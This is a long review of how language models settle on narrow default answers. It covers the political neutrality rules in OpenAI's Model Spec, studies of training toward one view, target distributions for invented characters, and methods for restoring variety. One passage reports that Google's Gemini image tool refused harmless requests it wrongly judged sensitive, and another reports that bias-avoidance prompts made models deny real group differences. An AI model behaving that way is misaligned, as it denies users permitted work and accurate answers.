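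In the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, 林 (2026) reports that objectivity remains a strong default in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only an explicit request can override a user-level principle, whereas hints in the context can override a guideline. As 林 describes it, the objectivity rule works like a user-level principle.

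The rule limits another part of the new Spec. Newsroom America reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. If a user has spent a month asking for help with a conservative newsletter, the model may use that history to choose a format or a topic, but should not use it to decide which side to take when the user asks about the voting age.

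OpenAI gives a principled reason for this kind of restraint. In *our approach to the model spec*, it says that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. The passage defends the Spec's order of authority among instructions, but the same reasoning supports political neutrality. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Spec, it similarly said that models should not steer users with an agenda but should still be willing to explore any perspective.

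Developers may also have a more self-interested reason to train neutrality. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the new version replaces, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A neutral answer serves that goal and also leaves political decisions to users. Users would see the same answer whichever purpose mattered more to developers, but only if the main aim was to avoid complaints would developers have chosen neutrality because it is safe.

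Anthropic's equivalent document is the Claude Constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action.

A written rule also doesn't show how models behave. According to 林, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully meet the new guidelines.

### How one-sided the answers are

Dierking and colleagues tested a model on survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They chose questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, with more than 65% of one group on one side and more than 65% of the other group on the opposite side. Before any further training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions. On a much smaller set of questions that divide atheists from Protestants, its answers split 52% to 48%.

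The 82% figure shows a strong lean, but it doesn't show how the model would answer in a chat, because the model had to choose between two options and couldn't decline, survey the views or suggest a compromise. A model with this lean might still give a balanced survey when a user asks an open question. The lean would then matter mostly for the fourth kind of answer, since it could affect which side gets the better arguments.

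In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, to three open models. They compared the probabilities that determine which answer a model gives with the percentages it writes when asked how opinion is divided. They measured entropy, which is lower when answers are more concentrated, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the percentages the models wrote, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' own answers.

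The models therefore described people as slightly more divided than they are, but then gave almost the same answer every time. On 37% of questions, a model told to answer as a typical member of a country was most likely to choose a different option from the one it gave the highest written percentage.

Describing opinion as evenly divided can make a model look more representative than it is. When OLMo-3.1-32B was given no instruction about a country, its percentages matched Mongolia's second best out of 66 countries and regions, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues explain that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so any nearly even set of percentages will match them. A model can therefore score well by cautiously guessing that every option is about equally popular, even if it knows nothing about the population.

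Both studies used multiple choice, which leaves out most of what people mean by a neutral answer. Dierking and colleagues also collected some free-text answers. On questions about individualism, a judge model placed 24% of one model's answers at the neutral midpoint and the rest on one side or the other. But the prompt told the model to explain its view, which makes taking a side more likely.

### Training a model toward one side

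The main experiment by Dierking and colleagues asks what happens to the other side's view when developers train a model to favour one. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions on which cultures differ:

- accepting or questioning hierarchy
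- putting the individual or the group first
- avoiding or tolerating uncertainty
- valuing achievement or quality of life
- favouring long-term or short-term benefits
- indulging or restraining one's desires

Each dimension has two opposite poles. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model toward each pole, for a total of 12 runs per combination of model and training settings. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. For RLHF, the researchers assigned the "human" preference labels. They kept about half the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

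The researchers measured the model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained pole when the prompt names no perspective. Steerability is the share on which it follows instructions to answer from either pole, and recognition is the share on which it can tell which answer matches a description of each pole. For these last two measures, a question counts only if the model succeeds for both poles. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. Its last column describes a later repair, in which the researchers trained the model only on recognition questions.

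| Multiple-choice questions not used in training | Before | After SFT toward one pole | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either pole when told | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The starting figure is automatically 50% because each dimension has one run toward each pole. The other changes are large, and they were about the same on questions about work and family, which the model had never seen in training, so the model had learned a general preference and not just a set of answers.

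The loss was much smaller when the model wrote in its own words. The judge model scored each free-text answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully adopts the requested view. When the prompt asked for the view the model had been trained against, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, about halfway to neutral. On average, the model still argued for the requested side, though in a multiple-choice evaluation alone it would have appeared almost unable to do so.

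In RLHF, where a larger β means a weaker penalty, models defaulted to the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. In free text, the default also moved further toward the trained pole as β rose. However, the ability to argue for the other pole fell during every run, and the models with the smallest β ended up among the least steerable. Long training may therefore harm steerability in ordinary prose more than strong reward pressure does.

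The DPO runs show that a default can change without much loss of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini came to favour the trained pole almost completely at every setting. Its steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at the weakest setting but fell below 25% at the strongest.

Dierking and colleagues also tested disagreement among the judgements by reversing the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions, to imitate a population split 75 to 25. At β = 1,000, the trained pole was the default on 93% of questions, practically the same as with unanimous judgements. With a 55 to 45 split, it was the default on 70%.

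### Can't or won't

A model that doesn't give the opposing view when told to might be unable to recognise which answer expresses that view, which Dierking and colleagues call a "can't" failure, or it might recognise the answer but not comply, which they call a "won't" failure. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right answer. On a smaller group, it recognised the answer but didn't give it, which is consistent with refusing the instruction.

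The recognition training was meant to test this explanation. It contained no instructions to adopt a view, yet steerability rose from almost zero to 95%, and the trained pole mostly remained the default. A developer could therefore keep a default and still restore the model's ability to depart from it.

This is good evidence that recognition and steerability are linked, but weaker evidence that failed recognition causes the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may help directly with the other. The free-text results also suggest that the model still understood the opposing view, because it could argue for it. It may simply have learned to pick the trained pole whenever it saw two options, regardless of the question.

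The political survey questions fit the explanation least well. Before training, the model could be steered to both groups' views on 46% of the questions but recognised both on only 13%, so steering often worked without recognition. Training toward one group lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%. A loss of recognition therefore can't explain the drop in steerability. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%.

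The multiple-choice scores are also limited because they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and some trained models gave both letters very little probability. In the six SFT runs on Llama-3.1 where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, steerability was still no higher than 0.9%, so that result holds. The multiple-choice results for RLHF are less certain. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

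### Choosing the mix of views

Recognition training restores the other view on request but leaves the default one-sided. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target q, which states how often each perspective should appear. If p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, training then maximises

average reward − (1 ÷ β) KL(model, starting model) − (1 ÷ η) KL(p, q)

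The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective. The third penalises a mix of perspectives that differs from the target, and a smaller η makes this penalty stronger. At the optimum, the share of perspective s is proportional to

(share of s under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × qₛ^α, where α = β ÷ (β + η)

If ordinary RLHF at β = 100 would produce one side of an argument 98% of the time and the target is an even split, setting η = 100 gives α = 0.5 and lowers the dominant side's share to 88%. Setting η = 1 gives α = 0.99 and lowers it to 51%. Among answers that express the same perspective, the relative probabilities are the same as under ordinary RLHF, so the better arguments for each side remain more likely than the weaker ones.

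Raising β also no longer eliminates the side with the lower reward. With η fixed at 1 and an even target, if one side's best answers earn 0.5 more reward than the other's, that side's share approaches 62% as β grows, compared with 100% under ordinary RLHF.

In practice, the method is looser than the formula. A judge model places sampled answers on the seven-point scale, and the training matches the target across all relevant prompts rather than for each one. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking the liberal side on gun control and the conservative side on taxes. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural because it doesn't require a model to change its position each time someone repeats a question. But in the example above, a user who asks only about gun control would get only the liberal side.

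The researchers tried the method in two runs, each rewarding one pole of one dimension while matching a target distribution on another. The rewarded pole's share of defaults rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. On the matched dimension, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The method therefore moved the mix of views in the intended direction but didn't reach the target. They didn't test whether it preserves steerability.

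Both targets gave the neutral midpoint no weight. In the run that matched a target on individualism, neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%, which accounts for most of the improvement. The judge marked as unusable both refusals and answers that say "it depends" without engaging with the situation, and training penalised these more than any usable answer. In this form, the method makes a model take sides more often, in proportions closer to the target. That suits distributional pluralism but works against an Overton-pluralistic survey. A developer who wanted balanced surveys could put most of the target's weight on the midpoint. The judge would then also need to separate answers that weigh both poles from answers that engage with neither, because the midpoint covers both kinds.

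### When neutrality is what training rewards

In every run, Dierking and colleagues trained a model toward one of two opposing views. They never trained a model to be neutral, whereas a developer following a rule like OpenAI's would reward the answer that takes neither view.

If neutrality behaves like the other poles, their results suggest that a neutral default would strengthen with training and spread to subjects the training never covered. A model trained to be even-handed about abortion might become even-handed about whether to plan a holiday in detail. It might also get worse at taking a side on request, such as writing a student's speech for one side of a debate or convincing dialogue for a novelist's bigoted character. OpenAI's rule lets users explicitly ask for a viewpoint, so it depends on this ability.

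The effect probably depends on which kind of neutral answer the training rewards. A model that learns to write balanced surveys keeps producing the arguments for each side during training, while a model that learns to decline produces neither. If this lack of practice contributes to the loss of steerability, training on refusals should reduce steerability more than training on surveys, even though both produce a model that takes no side. Training on middle positions might resemble the original experiment more closely, since a compromise is one more view that competes with the others.

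Researchers could test this with the same questions and models by rewarding surveys of viewpoints in one run, refusals in another and compromises in a third. They could then ask each model to argue for either side in its own words. The scores for these written answers would matter most, because a model that must choose between A and B can't give a neutral answer.

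## Inoffensive or representative: what the outputs should be compared with

A developer could agree that a chatbot gives the same bland answer almost every time and still see nothing wrong with it. Whether this default is a fault depends on what the outputs should look like, which can't be determined by counting them.

### The case for bland answers

Suppose a teacher asks for a maths problem about a family preparing for a celebration, and the model always writes about a birthday party. It could have chosen Christmas, Diwali, Eid or Hanukkah. The case for the birthday has three premises and a conclusion:

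1. The teacher left the choice of celebration open.
2. Some of the choices might offend somebody.
3. A birthday serves the purpose as well as any other celebration.
4. So the birthday is the better answer.

A teacher who makes an open request may still have a preference. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and a teacher in Jakarta might take it for granted that some of the families will celebrate Eid. A defender of the birthday can reply that a model can't act on unexpressed wishes, and that a teacher who wants Eid can ask for it. That reply is convincing for one worksheet, but it shows only that a birthday is an acceptable choice, not that the model should choose it every time. The reply also depends on the model's steerability, which training toward a default can weaken.

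Leaving a celebration out can offend too. A Muslim parent who never sees Eid in a year of worksheets has grounds for complaint, even though no single worksheet is objectionable. Treating Diwali as a risk may itself be insulting, because it implies that Hindu families are a delicate subject. Birthdays aren't inoffensive to everyone either, since Jehovah's Witnesses don't celebrate them. The best argument for defaulting to birthdays is that a model has fewer ways to get them wrong, whereas it can make mistakes about religious customs, such as giving a family lunch during the Ramadan fast. So the risks probably do differ, but less than they first appear to.

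A problem about a birthday works as well as any other for practising subtraction. But a publisher who wants 500 problems also wants a book that pupils of many backgrounds recognise. A defender of the chatbot's defaults can say that the publisher should ask for that, but nobody can ask on behalf of thousands of teachers who each request one problem. If those teachers wrote their own problems, their habits would differ, and no single habit would determine what most pupils read. When they all use the same chatbot, their pupils get problems shaped by its defaults instead.

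### One reply and a million replies

Even if a birthday is the better choice for any single worksheet, using one in every worksheet may not be, because some harms appear only across many outputs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls these distributional harms and contrasts them with instance harms, which a single output can cause, such as a slur. The sentence "he was a doctor" isn't harmful in itself, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender could do harm in aggregate.

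Scoring replies one at a time misses this, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose each celebration draws the following number of complaints per million worksheets.

| | Complaints per million | Always a birthday | Even split | Best mix if sameness has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 20 | 100% | 20% | 28% |
| Christmas | 21 | 0 | 20% | 23% |
| Diwali | 22 | 0 | 20% | 18% |
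| Eid | 22 | 0 | 20% | 18% |
| Hanukkah | 23 | 0 | 20% | 13% |
| Average complaints | | 20.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Cost of sameness | | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Total cost | | 30.0 | 23.6 | 23.5 |

If pᵢ is the share of worksheets about celebration i and cᵢ is its complaint rate, the average complaint rate is Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ. Moving any share to the birthday lowers that average, so a developer who counts only complaints should choose the birthday every time. This results in 1.6 fewer complaints per million than an even split. The choice doesn't depend on the size of the gap between complaint rates, so it would be the same if Christmas drew 20.001 complaints and the birthday 20.

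No set of fixed scores for single replies can make variety score higher than repeating the best answer. The average score of a mix can't exceed the score of its best answer, and matches it only when every answer in the mix has the top score.

The calculation needs a term that depends on the shares themselves to account for the harm of a million identical choices. The table uses 10 × Σᵢ pᵢ², where the sum is again the probability that two random picks match. With this term, always choosing the birthday becomes the worst of the three policies. Any weight above 0.5, not just 10, makes some variety worth having, because moving a little probability from the birthday to Christmas then lowers the sameness term by more than it raises the rest of the total.

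Real training can resemble the version that counts only complaints. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, an early chatbot. One reward model scored how much people would like a reply, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken rules such as "no stereotypes" in that conversation. Training then maximised the average combined reward. Sparrow breaks no such rule by calling one doctor "he" in a conversation, even if it does the same in many others.

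Sparrow's developers also added a KL penalty to stop training from collapsing onto a single high-reward reply. But such a penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, so if the starting model hardly ever mentioned Eid, the penalty would help keep Eid rare.

None of this proves that sameness does harm. If a model always names the same tree, the sameness presumably deserves almost no weight, and the bland default is fine. For celebrations, religions or jobs, someone has to argue that sameness deserves more weight, and then argue for a particular mix of outputs.

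### The missing target

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to justify a particular mix. They asked each of six models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents, and an equal split would be 50%.

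The models over-represent women in all three comparisons, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. A model whose true share was 50% would produce 23 or more women out of 30 only about three times in a thousand. The excess is 44 to 67 percentage points compared with actual chief executives and 27 to 50 points compared with residents. A model that made 40% of its chief executives women would over-represent women compared with actual chief executives but under-represent them compared with residents.

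Any distribution can serve as a comparator for a model's outputs, but it becomes a target only if someone has argued that the outputs ought to match it. Audits of the workers that models invent usually take their comparator from labour statistics or the census without making that argument. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem.

The full study contains 51,840 English texts from Qwen3.7-Max, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The requests covered 12 places (11 countries, plus England and Wales counted as one) and six roles: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner. Half the requests asked for a short story and half for a character description. Within each format, half left the person's traits open and half told the model to state gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Each model answered every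 version 30 times.

Another language model then recorded the traits that each text stated explicitly, without guessing from names or cultural cues. The table covers the requests that left traits unspecified, and counts only statements that matched a category in the population data.

| Trait | Texts that state it, median for each model | Highest rate in any set of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100% | 100% |
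| Race or ethnicity | 0 | 30% |
| Religion | 0 | 40% |
| Sexual orientation | 0 | 77% |

Avoiding sensitive categories would produce these omissions. Gender is sensitive too, but an English writer can hardly avoid "he" or "she". The character requests asked for family or community ties and "a few ordinary biographical details", so the models had some opportunity to mention religion. But the stories were limited to 120 words and the descriptions had to be under 170, and a person writing that briefly might leave out the same things. The study has no human-written texts for comparison, so the omissions are only weak evidence of avoidance.

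When the prompt required every trait, the models' choices differed greatly from the makeup of the resident population. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence for race, religion and sexual orientation was between 0.51 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models had matched the population exactly, chance alone would have produced no more than about 0.03.

Sexual orientation differed most, with divergences of 0.78 to 0.93. In the six places with suitable data, 94 to 98% of people are straight, so divergences this large are possible only if each model made fewer than a quarter of its characters straight on average. So although the models rarely mentioned orientation when they had the choice, they mostly chose a minority orientation when they had to state one. Being told to state an orientation may itself suggest that the answer should be notable. In a separate experiment, asking for traits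 one at a time changed some of the choices. These figures therefore don't show what the models would choose unprompted.

### What it takes to justify a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a target must make four commitments.

| Commitment | What someone has to decide | Choice in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Object and use | What to count, and for what purpose | Main characters across many texts, as a picture of present-day society |
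| Population | Whose representation counts, and why | Residents of the named place |
| Allocation | How to divide the characters among those people | Equal weight for each person |
| Measurement | Which data and categories to use | Census, survey and population estimates, mostly with each country's own categories |

The comparison is of a set of characters because no single invented person can be an error. A fictional chief executive can be a woman or a man, so a group can be left out only across many texts.

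Even when everyone agrees on the population, the target shares depend heavily on whether each person or each category gets equal weight. Weighting people equally gives each group its share of the population, while weighting categories equally gives every group the same share. The American religion data has seven categories, so an equal split would make 14.3% of characters Hindu, about 16 times the real share of 0.9%. The result of an equal split also depends on how the categories are defined. Splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants would raise the Christian total from 14.3% to 25% and lower every other group to 12.5%.

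Scoring the same texts against an equal split lowered the models' average divergence slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.56. Scores for individual combinations of trait, place, role and format changed more, by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, but the increases and decreases largely offset each other. The models came closest to a blend about two thirds of the way from the population shares to an equal split, so neither comparator describes what they do.

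The available data limit which comparisons anyone can make. The researchers found usable data on religion for 11 of the 12 places, on sexual orientation for six and on race or ethnicity for five. They made no comparison where the data didn't support one.

Zheng and colleagues measure distance but don't claim to have shown that it amounts to unfairness. Their score uses only the texts that state a trait, so a developer could meet the target with a model that almost never states one. Showing harm would also require evidence about who reads the texts and how the pattern affects them.

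Some developers may want to over-represent groups that fiction has neglected. Zheng and colleagues don't object, but they point out that "more diversity" isn't a target until someone says which groups should gain, by how much, whose share should shrink and why. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether the developers of a model that makes nine in ten chief executives women intended that share or overshot.

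### Residents or workers

For ordinary stories, Zheng and colleagues prefer to compare outputs with the resident population rather than the workforce. An invented chief executive isn't drawn from the real ones, so a story doesn't automatically have to reflect the share of women among them. That share also reflects schooling, hiring practices and discrimination, and a workforce target would carry their effects into fiction. But the place named in the request identifies the public that the story represents, and leaving some of its members out of a role needs a reason.

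They are right that a statistic's accuracy doesn't by itself justify using it as the standard. But their own choice is open to a similar challenge. The request names both a job and a place, and they acknowledge that the wording doesn't settle which one determines the population to compare with. Borders and migration rules shape who lives in a country, much as hiring shapes who runs its companies. They reply that living somewhere makes a person part of the public, whereas holding a job reflects who was hired. That is a reason to treat the two differently only if one already thinks stories should represent the public.

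Much of the population data includes people of all ages, so giving every resident equal weight means that young children count towards the expected mix of religions among chief executives. If the job is a good reason to leave them out, it may also be a good reason to leave out adults without the necessary experience. Each such exclusion moves the target closer to the workforce. Zheng and colleagues say that a target based on qualified people would need its own defence, but so does one that includes people who could not do the job.

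A resident target is also the same for every job, so about half of the American nurses and half of the American engineers in the stories would be women. A girl reading these stories would meet plenty of female engineers, which is a good reason to want this target. A reader who relied on the stories to learn about working life would conclude that the imbalance in engineering had disappeared. A workforce target would correct that impression but give the girl few female engineers to identify with.

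The choice therefore depends on what the texts are for. Matching each group's share of residents suits stories meant to show who belongs to a society. Matching its share of the workforce suits a company that wants realistic invented employees to test its software, and Zheng and colleagues accept this for simulating a workforce. A request for "a chief executive in the United States" could serve either purpose, and no single distribution suits both.

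### When the context has already settled the answer

Some requests don't state a trait but still imply what it should be. Google's Gemini chatbot handled such requests badly in February 2024, three weeks after Google enabled it to create pictures of people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that its images were misleading about the race of historical figures. Google stopped the tool from generating images of people.

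In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explains that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The tool had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

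A request for a picture of a Nazi soldier needn't mention race, because the historical context largely determines it. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, historical reconstruction is a different use, so it needs a different population to compare outputs with. A rule that calls for variety whenever the user hasn't specified a trait is wrong when the context already determines that trait. The argument for bland answers can fail for the same reason, since its first premise is that the user left the choice open. Raghavan doesn't explain how the tuning worked.

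In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) present the episode as one example of a wider problem, in which models mistakenly treat groups alike. Their other examples include Claude stating that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini suggesting Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They define difference awareness as the ability to treat groups differently where the situation calls for it.

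The researchers reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 equated fairness with ignoring group differences. They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. Four sets test facts, such as when American law lets an employer consider religion. The other four depend on values, such as whether a joke about one group is more harmful than the same joke about another.

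Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Prompting models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising real differences. Some models had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but with these prompts they answered that neither sex was.

Comparing the same model under different pressure to avoid bias gives useful evidence about safe defaults, because nothing else changes. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison on newer models, using the four sets that depend on values. On all four, instructions to remove bias lowered the share of real differences that GPT-5.6 recognised. The paper also tested a two-step prompt that has the model decide whether group membership matters before it answers.

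The table shows GPT-5.6's results on questions about whether Black or White Americans should get extra help to enter an occupation. The study reports the first column and the overall accuracy, and the second column follows from those figures.

| Prompt | Correct when groups should be treated differently | Correct when they should be treated alike | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 77% | 44% | 60% |
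| Told to remove bias | 25% | 91% | 58% |
| Two steps | 90% | 14% | 52% |

The instruction to remove bias barely changed GPT-5.6's overall accuracy. It made the model more likely to answer that neither group needs help, which was right for half of the questions. The two-step prompt made that answer less likely. Zhang and colleagues argue that models can recognise differences but use equal treatment as a shortcut. On these questions, neither prompt made GPT-5.6 better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

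Pressure to avoid bias can make a model give one bland answer more often, whether or not it fits. The pressure here came from a prompt rather than training, and the model chose between groups named in the question. A model that invents its own characters might respond differently.

Trusting the scores also requires accepting the answer key. It marks "no effort is needed" as wrong when Black Americans are under-represented in an occupation, and someone who opposes affirmative action would disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore advise people to choose the sets whose values they share. The factual sets are harder to dispute. For example, the American draft has applied only to men, so a model that treats the sexes alike when asked about it is wrong.

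## What restores variety, and what it costs

Developers and users have tried several ways to weaken defaults, and the results also give evidence about what causes each default. If a model repeats an answer because it is avoiding sensitive ones, a method that restores other harmless answers may still fail to restore the sensitive ones.

### Why raising the temperature does little

Before the software picks a token, the model gives each candidate a raw score called a logit. If the top answer's logit is g higher than the runner-up's, then at temperature T

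probability of top answer ÷ probability of runner-up = exp(g ÷ T)

When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, the gap between the logits for A and B was 14.75. That makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at a temperature of 1, and about 1,600 times as likely at the maximum temperature of 2. Without the instruction the gap was 6.5, so asking for a mix made the model's output more lopsided.

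A 70/30 split needs a temperature of about 17, which would ruin longer replies because the setting applies to every token. Suppose 100,000 unsuitable tokens each have a logit 30 below the best one. At T = 1, the chance of picking one of them is about one in 100 million. At T = 17, together they are about 17,000 times as likely as the best token.

Quality suffers well before that point. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B invent people, and more than 10% were called Astrid. When they raised the temperature, quality fell sharply. Neither study counted harmful or false answers at higher temperatures, but errors should become more common as unlikely tokens gain probability. Raising the temperature also only adds spread, so it can't make a model match a target in which some other answer is the most common.

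### Banning the favourite names

Between May and July 2026, Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated stories to compare eight ways of getting models to choose character names. Each story had to include five given elements in order, and each model wrote about 200 stories per condition. The table gives averages across models for six of the conditions. The last column is the share of names in English stories that appear in American birth records.

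| | Most common name | Five most common names | Real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 21% | 46% | 52% |
| Told to avoid clichéd names | 23% | 48% | 46% |
| Told not to use its 20 favourite names | 8% | 23% | 20% |
| Writes the story first, then adds names | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| A reviewer sends back overused names | 5% | 16% | 38% |
| Lists sets of names, and software rejects overused ones | 3% | 10% | 44% |

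The vague instruction to avoid clichés didn't help. Thirteen of the 20 models repeated names more often, although the average increase could be due to chance.

Banning a list of names worked better, but the models then overused other names. Gemma 3 27B had used Tiber 68 times, and under the ban it used Hemlock 44 times and Fitzwilliam 36 times. The most common name changed from Elias to Veyra in Ministral 3, and from Elara to Zog in one version of Qwen 3.6. Llama 3.3 70B had named characters in only 12% of its stories. With the list, it named them far more often, and used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

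The ban reduced repetition overall in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' data, although they conclude that bans merely displace it. The chance that two random characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, which raises the effective number of names (at order 2) from about 14 to about 61. New favourites brought back only about a fifth of the repetition that the ban removed. The main exception was Llama, whose repetition nearly tripled.

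When a rule only forbids some answers, the replacements depend on what the model was already likely to say and how it interprets the rule. A ban can therefore produce new favourites that nobody chose, which supports part of the claim about safe defaults. But Zorvath isn't a safer name than Sarah, so a new favourite isn't necessarily the least offensive option. The ban also made names more varied overall in nearly every model, whereas the claim is that prohibitions make answers less varied. And these bans were instructions in a prompt, which may work differently from penalties in training.

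Keeping a running count of names deals with new favourites better than a fixed list does. In the last method in the table, the model writes a story with placeholders, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. Software picks the most probable set in which each name belongs to fewer than 2% of characters, both in the model's ordinary stories and in the current run. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4%. Proposing several sets and drawing one at random, with no check for overuse, had already lowered it to 0.8%.

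The full method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Three readers, one of them the study's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They showed no significant preference between the full method's stories and ordinary ones, but 44 pairs is too few to detect a small loss of quality. The study didn't measure whether any of the methods led to more offensive content. It also didn't set a target for how often names should recur. Human authors reuse common names more often than the full method allows, so its names vary more than those in real fiction.

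### Asking for several answers at once

Most of that improvement came from verbalised sampling, a method by Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of collapse. The model lists several answers with a probability for each, and software draws one. A user who wants a country could write:

"Give five possible answers to the request 'Name a country', each with its probability. Sample at random from the full distribution."

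Suppose the model replies with Japan 0.35, Brazil 0.25, Kenya 0.20, Norway 0.12 and Peru 0.08. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses Japan if the number is below 0.35, Brazil if it is between 0.35 and 0.60, and so on.

The random draw needs to happen outside the model. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write lists of 20 random choices, the lists matched the requested shares closely but came out in nearly the same order every time. A user who always took the first item would keep getting the same answer.

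Zhang and colleagues argue that verbalised sampling works because a model gives the most typical response to each kind of request. The typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the typical response to a request for jokes with probabilities is a *distribution* of jokes, close to the one the model learned before post-training. In one of their examples, a model was asked to continue a story that began "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, it wrote three times that Elara had vanished and that her side of the bed was cold. With verbalised sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in a nightclub.

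The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, as measured by embeddings. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Asked for one | Asked for a list | Asked for a list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on the value of asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers within its first 100 when told to list them all, and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. For Llama 8B, asking for probabilities raised coverage by about one point. Someone who only wants many different answers may do as well with a plain list.

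Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on Tulu 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint for each training stage. The base model's poems scored 45% on their diversity scale. After DPO, the score was 11% with ordinary requests and about 30% with verbalised sampling. So a user who asked differently could still get most of the missing variety, and training had mainly changed how the model responded to ordinary requests.

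Quality fell only slightly. A judge model scored the poems about as highly as those from ordinary requests. Asking for several answers at once lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models, and quality rose in larger models when they reasoned before listing. On questions such as "Name a US state", nearly every answer was still correct. Zhang and colleagues also report no loss of factual accuracy or safety in separate tests. One version of the prompt asks only for answers with probabilities below 0.10. It deserves particular care because harm-avoidance training may have made some of those answers rare.

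Whether verbalised sampling comes close to a target distribution depends on the use. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). Web text is only a point of comparison, and matching it would also reproduce its omissions. A simulated opinion poll has an obvious target, the answers of real respondents. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew survey questions as 100 different people, and found a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. When GPT-4o instead stated how the public would answer, the distance was 0.22.

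For studies that need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the question, which cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety wasn't just noise. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the language a model reasons in broadens coverage of cultural knowledge and values.

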